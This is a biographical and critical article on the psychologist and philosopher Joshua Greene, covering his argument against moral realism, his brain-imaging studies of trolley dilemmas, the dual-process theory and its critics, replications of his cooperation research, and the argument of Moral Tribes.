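# Joshua Greene: from moral philosophy to moral neuroscience and machine ethics

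## A philosopher's education at Harvard and Princeton, to 2002

Joshua D. Greene is an American psychologist, neuroscientist and philosopher who studies how people make moral judgments. He has taught at Harvard University since 2006, and in January 2026 he became its first Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor of Civil Discourse, as the university announced in *Joshua D. Greene picked for civil discourse professorship*. He became known for experiments on the trolley problem, a pair of imaginary dilemmas about killing one person to save five. He has since written on political conflict, charity and the ethics of machines.

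Greene's degrees are in philosophy. He spent a brief time at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, before transferring to Harvard. His curriculum vitae dates his Harvard bachelor's degree to March 1997, but he gives his class as 1996 in *Joshua Greene*, a short note about himself for Harvard's Lowell House. He then completed his doctorate at Princeton in June 2002.

Greene's two advisers at Princeton were David Lewis and Gilbert Harman. Lewis worked mainly in metaphysics, the study of what exists and what makes statements true, and died in 2001, before Greene finished. Harman had argued that moral facts hold only relative to a moral framework. Peter Singer, a utilitarian who writes on animals and global poverty, sat on the dissertation committee. In the acknowledgments to his dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality* (2002), Greene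 recalls that he came to Princeton hoping to work with Lewis even though his own interest was ethics. That choice influenced the dissertation, whose central question is metaphysical.

He also thanks three mentors from his undergraduate years: the philosopher Derek Parfit, the economist Amartya Sen and the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Greene lists two early papers with Baron. The first, from 1996, concerns public goods, which are benefits such as clean air that everyone shares. People asked what they would pay for such a good often give nearly the same answer however much of it is on offer, so someone might pledge about as much to protect a few lakes as to protect many. Baron and Greene looked for the causes of this insensitivity. Their 2001 paper is about intuitions concerning declining marginal utility, the principle that each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's well-being than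 the one before. A hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which gives utilitarians a reason to favor a more equal distribution of money. Greene was thus publishing experimental psychology before he had his first degree, and his work on how well ordinary intuition tracks amounts of benefit was closely related to utilitarianism.

### The trolley problem and the theories behind it

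The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the trolley problem, and her fellow philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named it. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The stranger will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Most people say at once that turning the trolley is acceptable and that pushing the stranger is not.

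The numbers are the same in both cases, and philosophers have struggled to say what justifies the different answers. One suggestion comes from Immanuel Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is merely in the way. But Thomson imagined a side track that loops back toward the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley onto this track uses that person too, yet most people still think it acceptable.

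Deontology is the view that morality consists of rights and duties that can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. It fits the common reaction to the footbridge case. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Taken at face value, it implies that you should push. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

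Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. In an example Greene borrows from Harman, you turn a corner and find some youngsters setting fire to a cat for fun. Most people would say that this is wrong, and that it would remain wrong even if the whole community came to approve of it. That is a realist claim. Many utilitarians and deontologists are realists. Greene's position in 2002 was less common, since he rejected moral realism but still recommended utilitarianism.

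### The case against moral facts

The dissertation takes its title from Judith Viorst's children's book about a boy's dreadful day, and its terrible truth is that moral realism is false. Greene does not conclude that people should stop caring about one another. He separates two meanings of "moral", one concerning facts about right and wrong and the other concerning regard for other people's interests. He gives the example of Brett, who has made a promise that has become burdensome to keep. Brett considers how the other person would feel, weighs his own interests too, and reaches a decision that most people would find reasonable. He never asks what is right, because he thinks there is no fact about that. Greene regards Brett as moral in the second sense, which he considers the one that matters.

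The argument against realism is about what could make a moral claim true, not how anyone could know it. A skeptic may ask, just to be difficult, how you can be certain that Antarctica exists, but you can easily say that a large landmass at the South Pole makes the belief true. Greene wants a comparable answer for "lying is wrong". Strong moral feelings can't make that claim true, just as Sherlock Holmes's opinion can't make a suspect guilty.

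He argues by elimination. If an act is wrong, something else about it must make it wrong. Two situations that match atom for atom must also match morally, much as two screens with identical pixels must show the same picture. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. So if moral realism is true, some principles must connect value-neutral descriptions, such as "this is a lie", with moral ones, such as "this is wrong", and some of those principles must be necessarily true.

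Something then has to explain why these moral principles are true. Facts that could have been otherwise cannot explain a necessary truth. Necessary truths from outside morality, such as those of arithmetic, do not look relevant, although Greene admits that he has no argument for this and can only challenge his opponents to show how they might help. One moral principle can explain another, but they cannot explain the whole set without circularity. The realist therefore needs some fundamental principles that are true without explanation. Greene thinks these would have to be general, because a narrow one, such as a ban on lying to get money for luxuries, plainly needs a further explanation of why that is wrong.

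Some general statements, such as "all bachelors are men," need no explanation because the meanings of the words guarantee them. Moral principles do not seem to work this way. The philosopher G. E. Moore had pointed out that a person can agree that an act maximizes happiness and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Later philosophers proposed subtler definitions. One, which Greene adapts from Michael Smith, defines a wrong act as one we would disapprove of if we were fully informed and fully rational. Greene answers that when the rulers of ancient Israel declared it wrong for anyone but priests to enter the inner sanctuary of the Temple, they were not making a claim about ideally rational people.

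A realist can say instead that inquiry reveals what wrongness is, as chemistry revealed that water is H2O. But chemists could also explain how that structure gives water the properties we observe. Greene thinks anyone would feel cheated if a moral theorist said that wrongness simply is the failure to maximize happiness and that there is nothing more to say, because it still seems that there should be an explanation.

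The strength of this argument depends on whether we can accept moral principles that have no further explanation. Greene concedes that he has no conclusive argument that we can't. Mathematical axioms are a difficulty for him because they too seem necessary, unexplained and not true by definition, yet few people give up on mathematical facts. He replies that mathematical facts may reduce to physical or mental ones, and that in any case people from very different cultures agree far more readily about mathematics than about morals. But his main argument was supposed to work without any appeal to agreement. He also says little about the views that God or special "non-natural" properties ground morality, explaining that he cannot take them seriously and has little to offer those who do. A realist who accepts unexplained moral principles has no strong reason here to change her mind.

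### Why moral judgments feel like perception

If Greene is right, most people are badly mistaken about something as ordinary as morality, and he accepts that he must explain how this happened. He bases his explanation on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions and that people find their reasons afterward. Haidt and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately condemned the pair, then cited dangers the story had ruled out, and didn't change their minds when they ran out of reasons. Greene saw the same pattern in the trolley problem, where people answer confidently but struggle to say why. By 2001, he and colleagues in Princeton's psychology department had used brain imaging to test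 whether emotion could explain these answers.

Moral judgments that come easily feel like perception. A face just looks male, because evolved processes identify its sex without our awareness. But Greene argues that some faces really are male, whereas there are no moral facts for us to detect. In his view, the capacity for moral judgment evolved because it helped people live together, and when an act seems obviously wrong, people are projecting their own emotional response onto it. He acknowledges that this account cannot rule out moral facts on its own, because it explains why people would believe in them whether or not they existed. His case therefore still rests mainly on the metaphysical argument.

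### How talk of right and wrong worsens disputes

Greene thinks moral realism is false, but that the trouble caused by believing it matters more. Children absorb the morals of the people around them and come to experience them as plain fact. This does little damage in a small community where everyone has absorbed much the same morals. But in the modern world, people with very different upbringings have to share laws, resources and a planet with nuclear weapons. Two people who merely want different things may be able to strike a bargain, but if each believes that what she wants is obviously right, she will think the other is dishonest or willfully blind and be less willing to compromise.

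One of his examples is the abortion debate, in which one side asserts a fetus's right to life and the other a woman's right to choose. Greene likens the two sides to people with different color vision who argue over whether tomatoes and fire trucks are the same color. His remedy, which he calls revisionism, is to drop the language of right, wrong, rights and duties wherever it implies moral facts. An opponent of the death penalty would say only that she is against it, that it deters poorly, that it is hard to apply without racial bias and that it leads to irreversible mistakes.

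Most philosophers who shared Greene's doubts about moral facts wanted to leave moral language as it was. Richard Joyce, for example, proposed keeping moral facts as a useful fiction, because a tempted shoplifter who tells himself that stealing is wrong is more likely to resist. Greene calls Joyce's case surprisingly good, but his main complaint is that Joyce considers how moral talk works among people who share values and neglects its effects when people's values differ.

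As Greene says, whether the world would be more peaceful without such talk is an empirical question, and his evidence is thin. Much of it consists of remarks by negotiators and students of diplomacy. Roger Fisher, who directed the Harvard Negotiation Project, observed that governments win support at home by portraying an adversary as evil, and that the adversary then becomes harder to influence. The historian Arthur Schlesinger blamed the American war in Vietnam largely on the habit of treating foreign policy as a moral cause. Greene acknowledges that these writers speak from personal experience and that nobody had studied the effect scientifically. Their examples also show only the harm such talk can do. Greene asks whether the human rights movement could achieve its ends without talk of rights, which is a much harder test for his proposal than Vietnam.

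### Recommending utilitarianism without moral truth

People who gave up the language of rights and duties would still need a way to decide on common policies, and Greene recommends utilitarianism. He begins with the reasons people hate it. It can tell you to lie, or to give nearly everything you own to strangers. In another of Thomson's cases, it seems to tell a surgeon to kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Greene proposes it as a public standard for judging actions and policies, not as a guide to all of moral life. Its advantage is that happiness and suffering matter to nearly everyone in roughly the same way. Supporters of legal abortion can admit that restrictions would have some good effects, and opponents can admit the same of keeping it legal, so the two sides at least have a common subject to discuss.

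Greene denies that anything is right, but he still recommends a moral theory, because he thinks "ought" does not need moral facts behind it. If I want soup and not salad, I ought to order the soup, simply because I want it. He likewise recommends utilitarianism because people who understood where their moral intuitions come from would probably choose it. It follows, he writes, "not logically from the truth about morality, but psychologically". Since he offers utilitarianism as a practical guideline, it only has to work in the world as it is, whereas a theory that claims to be true must survive every conceivable counterexample. Greene therefore feels free to ignore the more fantastic cases.

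The reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves the recommendation dependent on a prediction about what informed people would want, and Greene calls his own views on this speculative. Someone who understood all the psychology and still preferred a system of rights would not be making a mistake. Greene also notes that almost everyone agrees that happiness matters, but almost no one agrees that it is all that matters. A person who believes that abortion is killing can care about happiness and still refuse to let it decide the question.

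He later softened the premise. In *Joshua Greene on Morality, Psychology, and Trolley Problems*, a 2021 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Greene allowed that there might be abstract moral truths like those of mathematics. But he said "we have no reliable access" to them, and so "for practical purposes, I am not a moral realist". In 2002 he had insisted that his doubt concerned what could make a moral claim true, not how anyone could know it. By 2021 his argument rested on the doubt about knowledge. The newer position is easier to defend because it no longer requires him to show that moral facts are impossible.

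The rest of Greene's reasoning had changed little. He still argued that groups that disagree have to make trade-offs, that trade-offs need a common currency, and that the quality of conscious experience is the best one available. He now called this view deep pragmatism. Carroll asked whether an individual might have rights that hold even when violating them would benefit a hundred others. Greene answered that people are biased and overrate their own foresight, so a world in which they routinely sacrificed one another for the greater good would be worse, and a sensible utilitarian would discourage the practice. He thought sacrifice acceptable where the need was clear, as with conscription to stop Hitler. His answer gives a utilitarian good reason to respect rights in practice, but only as long as doing so leads to better outcomes.

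## Brain imaging and the dual-process theory, 1999 to 2008

Greene began imaging brains while he was still a graduate student in philosophy. He teamed up with the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen around 1999, according to the Harvard Gazette's October 2007 article *Tracking down the seat of moral reasoning*. Cohen directed Princeton's Center for the Study of Brain, Mind, and Behavior and worked on cognitive control, the ability to stick to a goal despite habit and distraction. John Darley, a social psychologist known for his research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies, joined them. After his doctorate, Greene stayed in Cohen's laboratory as a postdoctoral fellow until 2006.

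Part of the idea came from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had written about people with damage to the front of the brain. The most famous was Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 but became impulsive and unreliable. Damasio described this condition as being able "to know, but not to feel". Greene thought that knowing and feeling might also be separate in the trolley problem. We think it is better to save five people than one, but feel we must not push the man off the footbridge.

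### The first scans

The first results appeared in *Science* in September 2001 as *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, by Greene, Cohen, Darley and two colleagues. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood flow to show which brain areas are more active during a task. The signal is too noisy for researchers to learn much from one pair of dilemmas, so the team needed one set like the footbridge case and another like the switch case. They had to guess which features of the two cases mattered.

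Greene and his colleagues called a dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure someone, if the victim was a particular person or group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. They reasoned that a person who diverts a trolley only "edits" a harm already on its way, whereas a person who pushes a stranger "authors" a new one. The personal dilemmas included throwing people off a sinking lifeboat and taking one person's organs to save five. All other moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, counted as impersonal.

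The team ran two experiments with nine undergraduates in each. The students read 60 dilemmas in the scanner, some of them non-moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. They had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Personal moral dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal or non-moral ones in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, which holds information for immediate use, although one of these differences did not recur in the second experiment. In most of these areas, impersonal moral dilemmas and non-moral dilemmas produced similar levels of activity.

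The team also predicted that if the thought of pushing someone sets off an automatic emotional response, the few people who approve of pushing should be slow to answer, because they have to overcome that response. People are similarly slow to name the color of green ink when the word printed in it is "red", because they have to overcome their automatic reading of the word. In the second experiment, approvals did take longer than disapprovals, but only for personal dilemmas. To check whether people are simply slow to give unusual answers, the team had included cases such as the crying baby dilemma, in which villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers and you must smother your own baby or its crying will get everyone killed, including the baby. Most of the students approved of smothering the baby, but approval was still slow.

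Greene and his colleagues called their conclusion descriptive and said they had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong. Their sample of nine people was small, and for technical reasons the scans missed the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that Damasio considered important to moral judgment. The study also compared kinds of dilemma rather than kinds of answer, as the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. It could show that the footbridge case is more emotional than the switch case, but not that people who approve of pushing think differently from people who don't.

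### Comparing the two answers

Greene and his colleagues next addressed this gap in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (*Neuron*, 2004). They looked only at personal dilemmas and divided them by how long people took to answer. The crying baby dilemma is a typical hard one. In a typical easy one, a teenage mother considers killing her unwanted newborn, and nearly everyone condemns it at once.

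Hard dilemmas produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which tends to become active when a person must choose between competing responses, moral or otherwise. They also produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area toward the front and side of the brain that researchers associate with abstract reasoning and cognitive control. The team then compared the two answers within the hard dilemmas. When people gave the utilitarian answer, the front part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active, as was part of the right parietal lobe.

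An area near the back of the brain that the team had linked to emotion was also more active when people gave utilitarian answers. Greene and his colleagues admitted that this counted against the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgment is all cognition and the alternative all emotion, but they kept their main interpretation. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as a bad habit of adjusting the theory to fit whichever area is active. They also object more generally to reverse inference, which means working backward from an active brain area to the mental process behind it. This is reliable only if the area has one function, and most of these areas have several. The areas Greene linked to emotion in 2001 largely belong to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, which is active when people daydream and, according to some recent work, when they hold detailed information in mind.

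### A flaw in the response times, and a new experiment

The response times from 2001 turned out to be misleading. The psychologist Liane Young reanalyzed them and alerted Greene to the problem, and Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues published a similar reanalysis in 2009. Some of the "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push a hated boss off a building, were easy to judge. Almost everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When McGuire's team removed the dilemmas in which fewer than 5 percent of people approved of the action, approvals were no longer slower than disapprovals.

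In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene conceded the point and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". But he thought McGuire's team went too far in concluding that his theory had lost its support, partly because they had ignored an experiment, published in *Cognition* in 2008, that he and his colleagues had run partly in response to Young's discovery.

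The 2008 experiment used only hard dilemmas in which the harmful act would clearly save more lives. The text appeared on a screen one character at a time while a stream of digits scrolled beneath it. In one condition people only judged the dilemma, while in the other they also pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. If utilitarian judgments depend on effortful reasoning, this extra task should interfere with them but not with deontological judgments. The task slowed utilitarian judgments and had no significant effect on how long deontological judgments took. An intervention like this is better evidence than a brain scan, which can only show that an area is active when people judge in a certain way.

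The second prediction was that people busy looking for 5s would also give fewer utilitarian answers, but they gave just as many. The researchers suggested that people had been determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* made the good objection that this explanation makes sense only if people knew in advance which answer they wanted. The article also suggested a simpler explanation of the slowing. Utilitarian judgments often depend on counting lives, so a stream of numbers might confuse people who are trying to count. A stream of letters or faces would have been a better test.

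Greene also had to explain why utilitarian judgments are not slower in general if they take more effort. He divided the participants by how often they gave utilitarian answers. Those who seldom did so were slow when they did, as the theory predicts. Those who often did so gave utilitarian answers faster than the alternative when they did not also have to watch for digits. He proposed that some additional process speeds up habitual utilitarians' utilitarian judgments, and left the matter to future research.

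### What the theory claims

These experiments led to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that automatic emotional responses tend to support deontological judgments and controlled reasoning tends to support utilitarian ones. The labels describe the judgments, whether or not the people making them know any moral philosophy. Refusing to push the stranger, for example, counts as deontological because it is easy to justify in terms of rights and hard to justify by counting lives.

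Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually good enough. Manual mode is slow, but it can handle a scene the manufacturer never planned for. Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making* describes how he later qualified the comparison. In a 2010 experiment, he varied the number of lives at stake and the chance of saving them. As people weighed these, they showed activity in brain areas that assign value to things like food and money, which evolved earlier than the areas we reason with. Greene concluded that reasoning can't choose a goal without some help from emotion, whereas a camera's manual mode works without the automatic settings.

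In his reply to McGuire, Greene also separated the claim that two kinds of process compete from the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, which was only an early guess about what sets off the emotional response. Readers had often treated the two ideas as one, but Greene pointed out that the first could be completely right even if the second was completely wrong.

He replaced the guess in a 2009 paper, where he and his colleagues argued that people object most strongly when the agent uses "personal force", meaning that the force of his own muscles directly moves the victim, and also intends the harm as a means to the goal. Personal force made a difference only when the harm was intended. Bence Bago and a large group of collaborators tested this in 45 countries in a study published in 2022. People everywhere objected more when the killing involved personal force, but the interaction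 between force and intention replicated clearly only in Western samples. These results are strong evidence about what triggers the objection to pushing, but they don't show that the objection is emotional or that people who overcome it do so by reasoning.

### Patients with brain damage

Some of the best evidence on that question comes from patients. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that contributes to emotion. On hard personal dilemmas, the patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as people without such damage, by Greene's account. Two other teams reported similar results, one of them in patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion. These results match the theory's prediction that people become more willing to push when they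 lose the emotional response but can still reason.

Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza disagreed, arguing that the damage in these patients extended to an area Greene had associated with utilitarian reasoning, so his theory should have predicted fewer utilitarian judgments. Greene replied that the relevant damage was to the middle of the frontal lobes, which left the patients with no emotional response to override but spared the part of the brain they needed for utilitarian reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen find little evidence in the earlier scans for this division between emotional and reasoning areas. Even so, the patients' answers went in the direction Greene's theory requires, and they would be hard to explain with a theory that gave emotion no role.

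A later finding is harder to fit with the theory. In 2022 Jack van Honk and colleagues reported that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a structure central to emotion, made more deontological judgments than usual. This can be reconciled with the theory, because these patients also have trouble working out which actions will lead to which results. But damage to emotional areas does not always make people utilitarian.

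### Is the intuitive answer always deontological?

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues argued in 2012 that Greene had confused the moral content of an answer with how intuitive it is. In the footbridge case the deontological answer is also the intuitive one, so a brain scan can't show which of the two explains a difference between answers. Kahane's team therefore added cases in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. For example, most people readily approve of a white lie that spares someone pain, and insisting on the truth takes effort. The team found that brain activity varied mostly with how intuitive the answer was and little with whether it was utilitarian.

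In the title of their 2013 reply, Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene asked whether these "counter-intuitive" deontological judgments are really counterintuitive. That is a fair question about particular cases, but Kahane's general point is hard to reject, since many everyday intuitions favor the better outcome. The theory is easier to defend if it covers only dilemmas like the footbridge case, where a person must do something awful to bring about a greater good.

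The dilemmas also represent the philosophical theories poorly. Quinlan and Cohen report that five professional philosophers reviewed a set other researchers had adapted from Greene's, and judged that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. Quinlan and Cohen object to labeling answers as utilitarian or deontological at all, because a person might pull the switch for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism, or might intend to follow a principle and make a mistake. They conclude that the dual-process theory can't be falsified. That goes too far, because they also describe several experiments that contradict its predictions.

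Many of those experiments concern speed and effort. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested more than 1,400 people. Those who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for those who had to wait. The difference was small, not statistically significant, and the opposite of what the theory predicts. A mental load made no significant difference either. In another experiment, people gave a quick first answer and then a considered one. Almost nine in ten of those who ended with a utilitarian answer had started with it. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found that even people who give the deontological answer feel drawn to the utilitarian one, including when they are under mental load. It seems both considerations often occur to people right away.

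Rehren's 2024 review combined 68 studies with about 14,000 participants that used time limits, mental load or similar methods, and concluded that the results undermine this line of support for the theory. Fahrenwaldt's 2025 meta-analysis was more favorable to Greene's theory. Intuitive thinking raised the odds of a deontological answer by a factor of 1.18 overall, and by 1.30 in dilemmas that involve both personal force and using the victim as a means, where Greene expects the largest effect. But the effect is small even there. If half of the people who deliberate would refuse to push, an odds ratio of 1.30 means that about 57 percent of those who go with their intuition would refuse.

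A version of the theory that relies less on speed may do better. In 2013 Fiery Cushman, a former postdoctoral researcher with Greene, proposed that the real contrast is between two ways of assigning value. One attaches a bad feeling directly to an action, such as pushing, because of what followed from such actions in the past. The other works out what the action will lead to this time. A simple calculation of the second kind, such as weighing five lives against one, can be quick.

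### The secret joke

In 2001 Greene had declined to draw any moral conclusion from his data, but a few years later he drew one in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul", a long essay in a collection on moral psychology. The title comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who joked that Kant had set out to prove, in a way that would baffle ordinary people, that ordinary people were right. Greene claims that deontological philosophy is largely rationalization. People have strong feelings that certain acts are forbidden, and philosophers then construct theories of rights and duties that agree with those feelings.

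Greene asks us to imagine a woman named Alice who goes on many dates and always has a reason for liking or disliking the man, such as that he was witty or full of himself. Then a friend notices that every man she likes is unusually tall. Alice's reasons may sound sensible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they picked out the tall men every time, so we suspect that she is really responding to height. Greene thinks deontologists are in a similar position. Most of us feel that we must save a child drowning in front of us, but that we may ignore a child starving far away. Philosophers have offered principled reasons for the difference. Greene attributes it to our ancestors having lived among people they could see and touch, which left us with emotions that respond to suffering nearby and hardly at all to suffering on another continent.

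He makes a related argument about punishment. People often say they want to punish criminals to deter others, but experiments suggest that the punishments they choose follow their outrage instead. In his view, retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not it does any good, turn this outrage into a theory. Greene admits that the whole case is speculative and will not settle the matter.

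The argument depends heavily on the coincidence. Alice's friend can compare her reasons with her choices because height is obviously separate from wit. It is less clear that a feeling is separate from a moral reason. A person may feel horror at pushing the stranger because she sees that she would be using him as a tool. If so, her feeling is a response to the reason the deontologist gives, and it is no coincidence that the feeling and the reason agree.

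### Berker's objection and Greene's answer

The Harvard philosopher Selim Berker published the best-known criticism, "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience", in 2009. He thought the most promising version of Greene's argument went roughly like this: our intuitions about the footbridge case respond to how personal the harm is, and how personal a harm is makes no moral difference, so we should not trust those intuitions. Berker objects that the argument depends entirely on the second premise, which no brain scan could establish. It is a moral judgment, which we reach by thinking about cases. Once we accept it, we can dismiss the intuition without knowing which part of the brain produced it. Someone who rejects it can say that utilitarian reasoning goes wrong, because it overlooks something that matters.

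Greene answered in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality", which appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2014. He agreed that science cannot produce a moral conclusion without a moral premise. But the premise may be one that everybody already accepts, so that only the scientific finding is new. Suppose a study finds that juries give harsher sentences to defendants of one race. The study tells us that race affects sentences, which we already agree it should not. Greene thinks personal force is similar. If a friend called from the trolley tracks to ask whether to kill one person to save five, you would not tell him that it depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch.

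This reply is good but limited. People can't easily tell by introspection that personal force affects their judgment, so it took experiments to find out. But those experiments asked people questions rather than scanning their brains, so Berker could accept the reply and still hold that neuroscience is normatively insignificant. The reply also doesn't refute the deontologist, who can agree that the use of muscle is morally irrelevant and still think it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley. In Greene's own experiments, personal force mattered only when the harm was intended, so the intuition can't be a response to muscle alone.

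His second argument, which does not depend on finding an irrelevant factor, is that automatic responses are only as good as the experience that shaped them, whether that was our own, our culture's or our ancestors' through natural selection. A driver can rely on instinct on a familiar road, but it would be a miracle if someone who had never seen a car had good driving instincts. Greene calls this the No Cognitive Miracles Principle and argues that we should rely less on intuition and more on reasoning when we face problems that are new to us, such as climate change. He suggests that we should do the same when people disagree about a moral problem but agree on the facts, because at least one side's intuitions are probably unreliable.

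Berker's objection has less force here, because the principle is about when intuitions are likely to be reliable, and psychology plainly bears on that. But following the principle only requires us to reason, which Kantians also do. Greene still has to claim that Kantian reasoning is mostly rationalization in order to argue from manual mode to utilitarianism. His experiments studied how ordinary people respond to dilemmas in a minute or less, which is weak evidence about how philosophers arrive at a theory over many years.

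## The Harvard laboratory, Moral Tribes and work on conflict, 2006 to 2026

Greene returned to Harvard in 2006 as an assistant professor in the psychology department. According to his curriculum vitae, he became the John and Ruth Hazel Associate Professor of the Social Sciences in 2011 and a full professor in 2014. He has held the Lin chair in civil discourse since January 2026.

The Society for Philosophy and Psychology gave Greene its Stanton Prize in 2012, and Harvard gave him the Roslyn Abramson Award for undergraduate teaching in 2013. The Association for Psychological Science elected him a fellow in 2018, and the Society of Experimental Psychologists did the same in 2019. In May 2026 he won Harvard's Faculty Prize for Excellence in General Education for his course on the evolution of morality, as Dau (2026) reported in *Joshua Greene receives Faculty Prize for Excellence in General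 Education*.

### The Moral Cognition Lab

At Harvard, Greene set up the Moral Cognition Lab, which runs behavioral experiments and brain scans. According to his faculty page, the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Joshua D. Greene*, the lab applied the contrast between automatic and controlled thinking to subjects beyond trolley dilemmas, such as dishonesty, punishment and belief in God.

In a 2009 experiment on dishonesty, Greene and the graduate student Joseph Paxton scanned the brains of people who could win money by predicting coin tosses. In some rounds the players reported their own results, and some claimed to be right improbably often. The honest players showed no extra activity in areas linked to self-control when they had the chance to cheat, which suggests that they were not struggling against temptation. Amitai Shenhav, another graduate student, ran the 2010 experiment on weighing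 the number of lives at stake against the chance of saving them. He later worked with Greene and the postdoctoral fellow David Rand on a study which found that people who trust their first answers to tricky arithmetic problems are more likely to believe in God.

Fiery Cushman, who helped with the experiments on personal force, also led a study of harmful omissions. Most people think it is worse to cause a death than to let one happen. Cushman found that people who condemned harmful omissions as well as harmful acts had more activity in brain areas linked to cognitive control, so the distinction seems to come automatically. Steven Frankland, first a doctoral student and then a postdoctoral researcher, studied how the brain combines concepts into thoughts. Greene also worked with Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School on how to get people to reason impartially, and with the postdoctoral researcher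 Lucius Caviola on charity.

### Cooperation under time pressure

In September 2012 Rand, Greene and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak published "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed" in *Nature*. They asked whether people are instinctively selfish and must restrain themselves, or instinctively cooperative until they think about it. The Harvard Gazette's *Rapid acts of kindness* (2012) reported that, in a series of experiments, people who decided quickly acted less selfishly.

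The experiment that later drew the most scrutiny used a game for four strangers. Each player gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split evenly. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with $8. But each player gets back only half of what she puts in, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. The researchers told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. The students who decided quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money.

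Rand and his colleagues attributed this to habit. In daily life we deal with the same people repeatedly, and cooperating usually benefits us, so it becomes our first impulse. It doesn't benefit us in a single anonymous game, and people who stop to think are more likely to notice this.

About half the participants missed the 10-second limit, and the researchers excluded people who had not followed the timing instructions. In these games, people who answer quickly tend to be more generous. Dropping the slow people from the hurried group therefore leaves it unusually generous, while the group that had to wait keeps its slow people. This could produce a difference even if hurrying changed nobody's decision. With everyone included, the gap in this experiment fell to 8.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that it was significant when they combined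 the experiment with a similar one they had run online.

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) was a much larger test, combining results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 people under a plan that Rand had helped to prepare. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 0.37 points less than the group that waited. When the researchers excluded people who had ignored the timing, a gap of 10.37 points appeared, much as in the original study. You would expect this pattern if the exclusions created the gap.

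The replication also has a weakness, because about two thirds of the hurried group took longer than 10 seconds. The wider evidence gives little support, however, to the idea that time pressure works on people who really feel it. Across 82 experiments that used time pressure, mental load and other methods to make people rely on intuition, contributions rose by about 2 percentage points. Without six experiments that told people to trust emotion over reason, the rise was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Such instructions may also hint at the answer the experimenter wants. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes a later experiment with a stricter limit, in which hurried players took about 5 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for the others, and gave slightly less. Time pressure alone now seems unlikely to make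 people more generous.

### The argument of Moral Tribes

Greene used the cooperation study in *Moral Tribes* (2013), which begins with the tragedy of the commons. Herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding another animal, but if they all do this, the animals eat the pasture bare. Greene calls this the problem of "me versus us" and thinks morality evolved to solve it. We care about other people, get angry at those who cheat and feel ashamed when we cheat. These feelings reward cooperation and punish selfishness, so a group can work together without everyone calculating what is best.

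This part of the argument does not depend on the 2012 result, because guilt and anger can hold a group together even if people in a hurry are no more generous than anyone else. But the replications make it harder to claim that our first impulse toward strangers is to cooperate.

Greene then imagines several tribes of herders, separated by a forest. One gives every family the same number of sheep, while another divides the land into private plots and lets each family manage its own. Each system works well enough. Then a fire destroys the forest, and the tribes all move onto the new pasture that replaces it. Each thinks its own rules are common sense, so they fight. Greene calls this the tragedy of commonsense morality, and in *Deep Pragmatism*, a talk for the website Edge, he described it as the fundamental moral problem of the modern world. The feelings that make people loyal to their own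 group evolved in groups that were competing with one another, so they solve the problem of selfishness within a group ("me versus us") but worsen conflict between groups ("us versus them").

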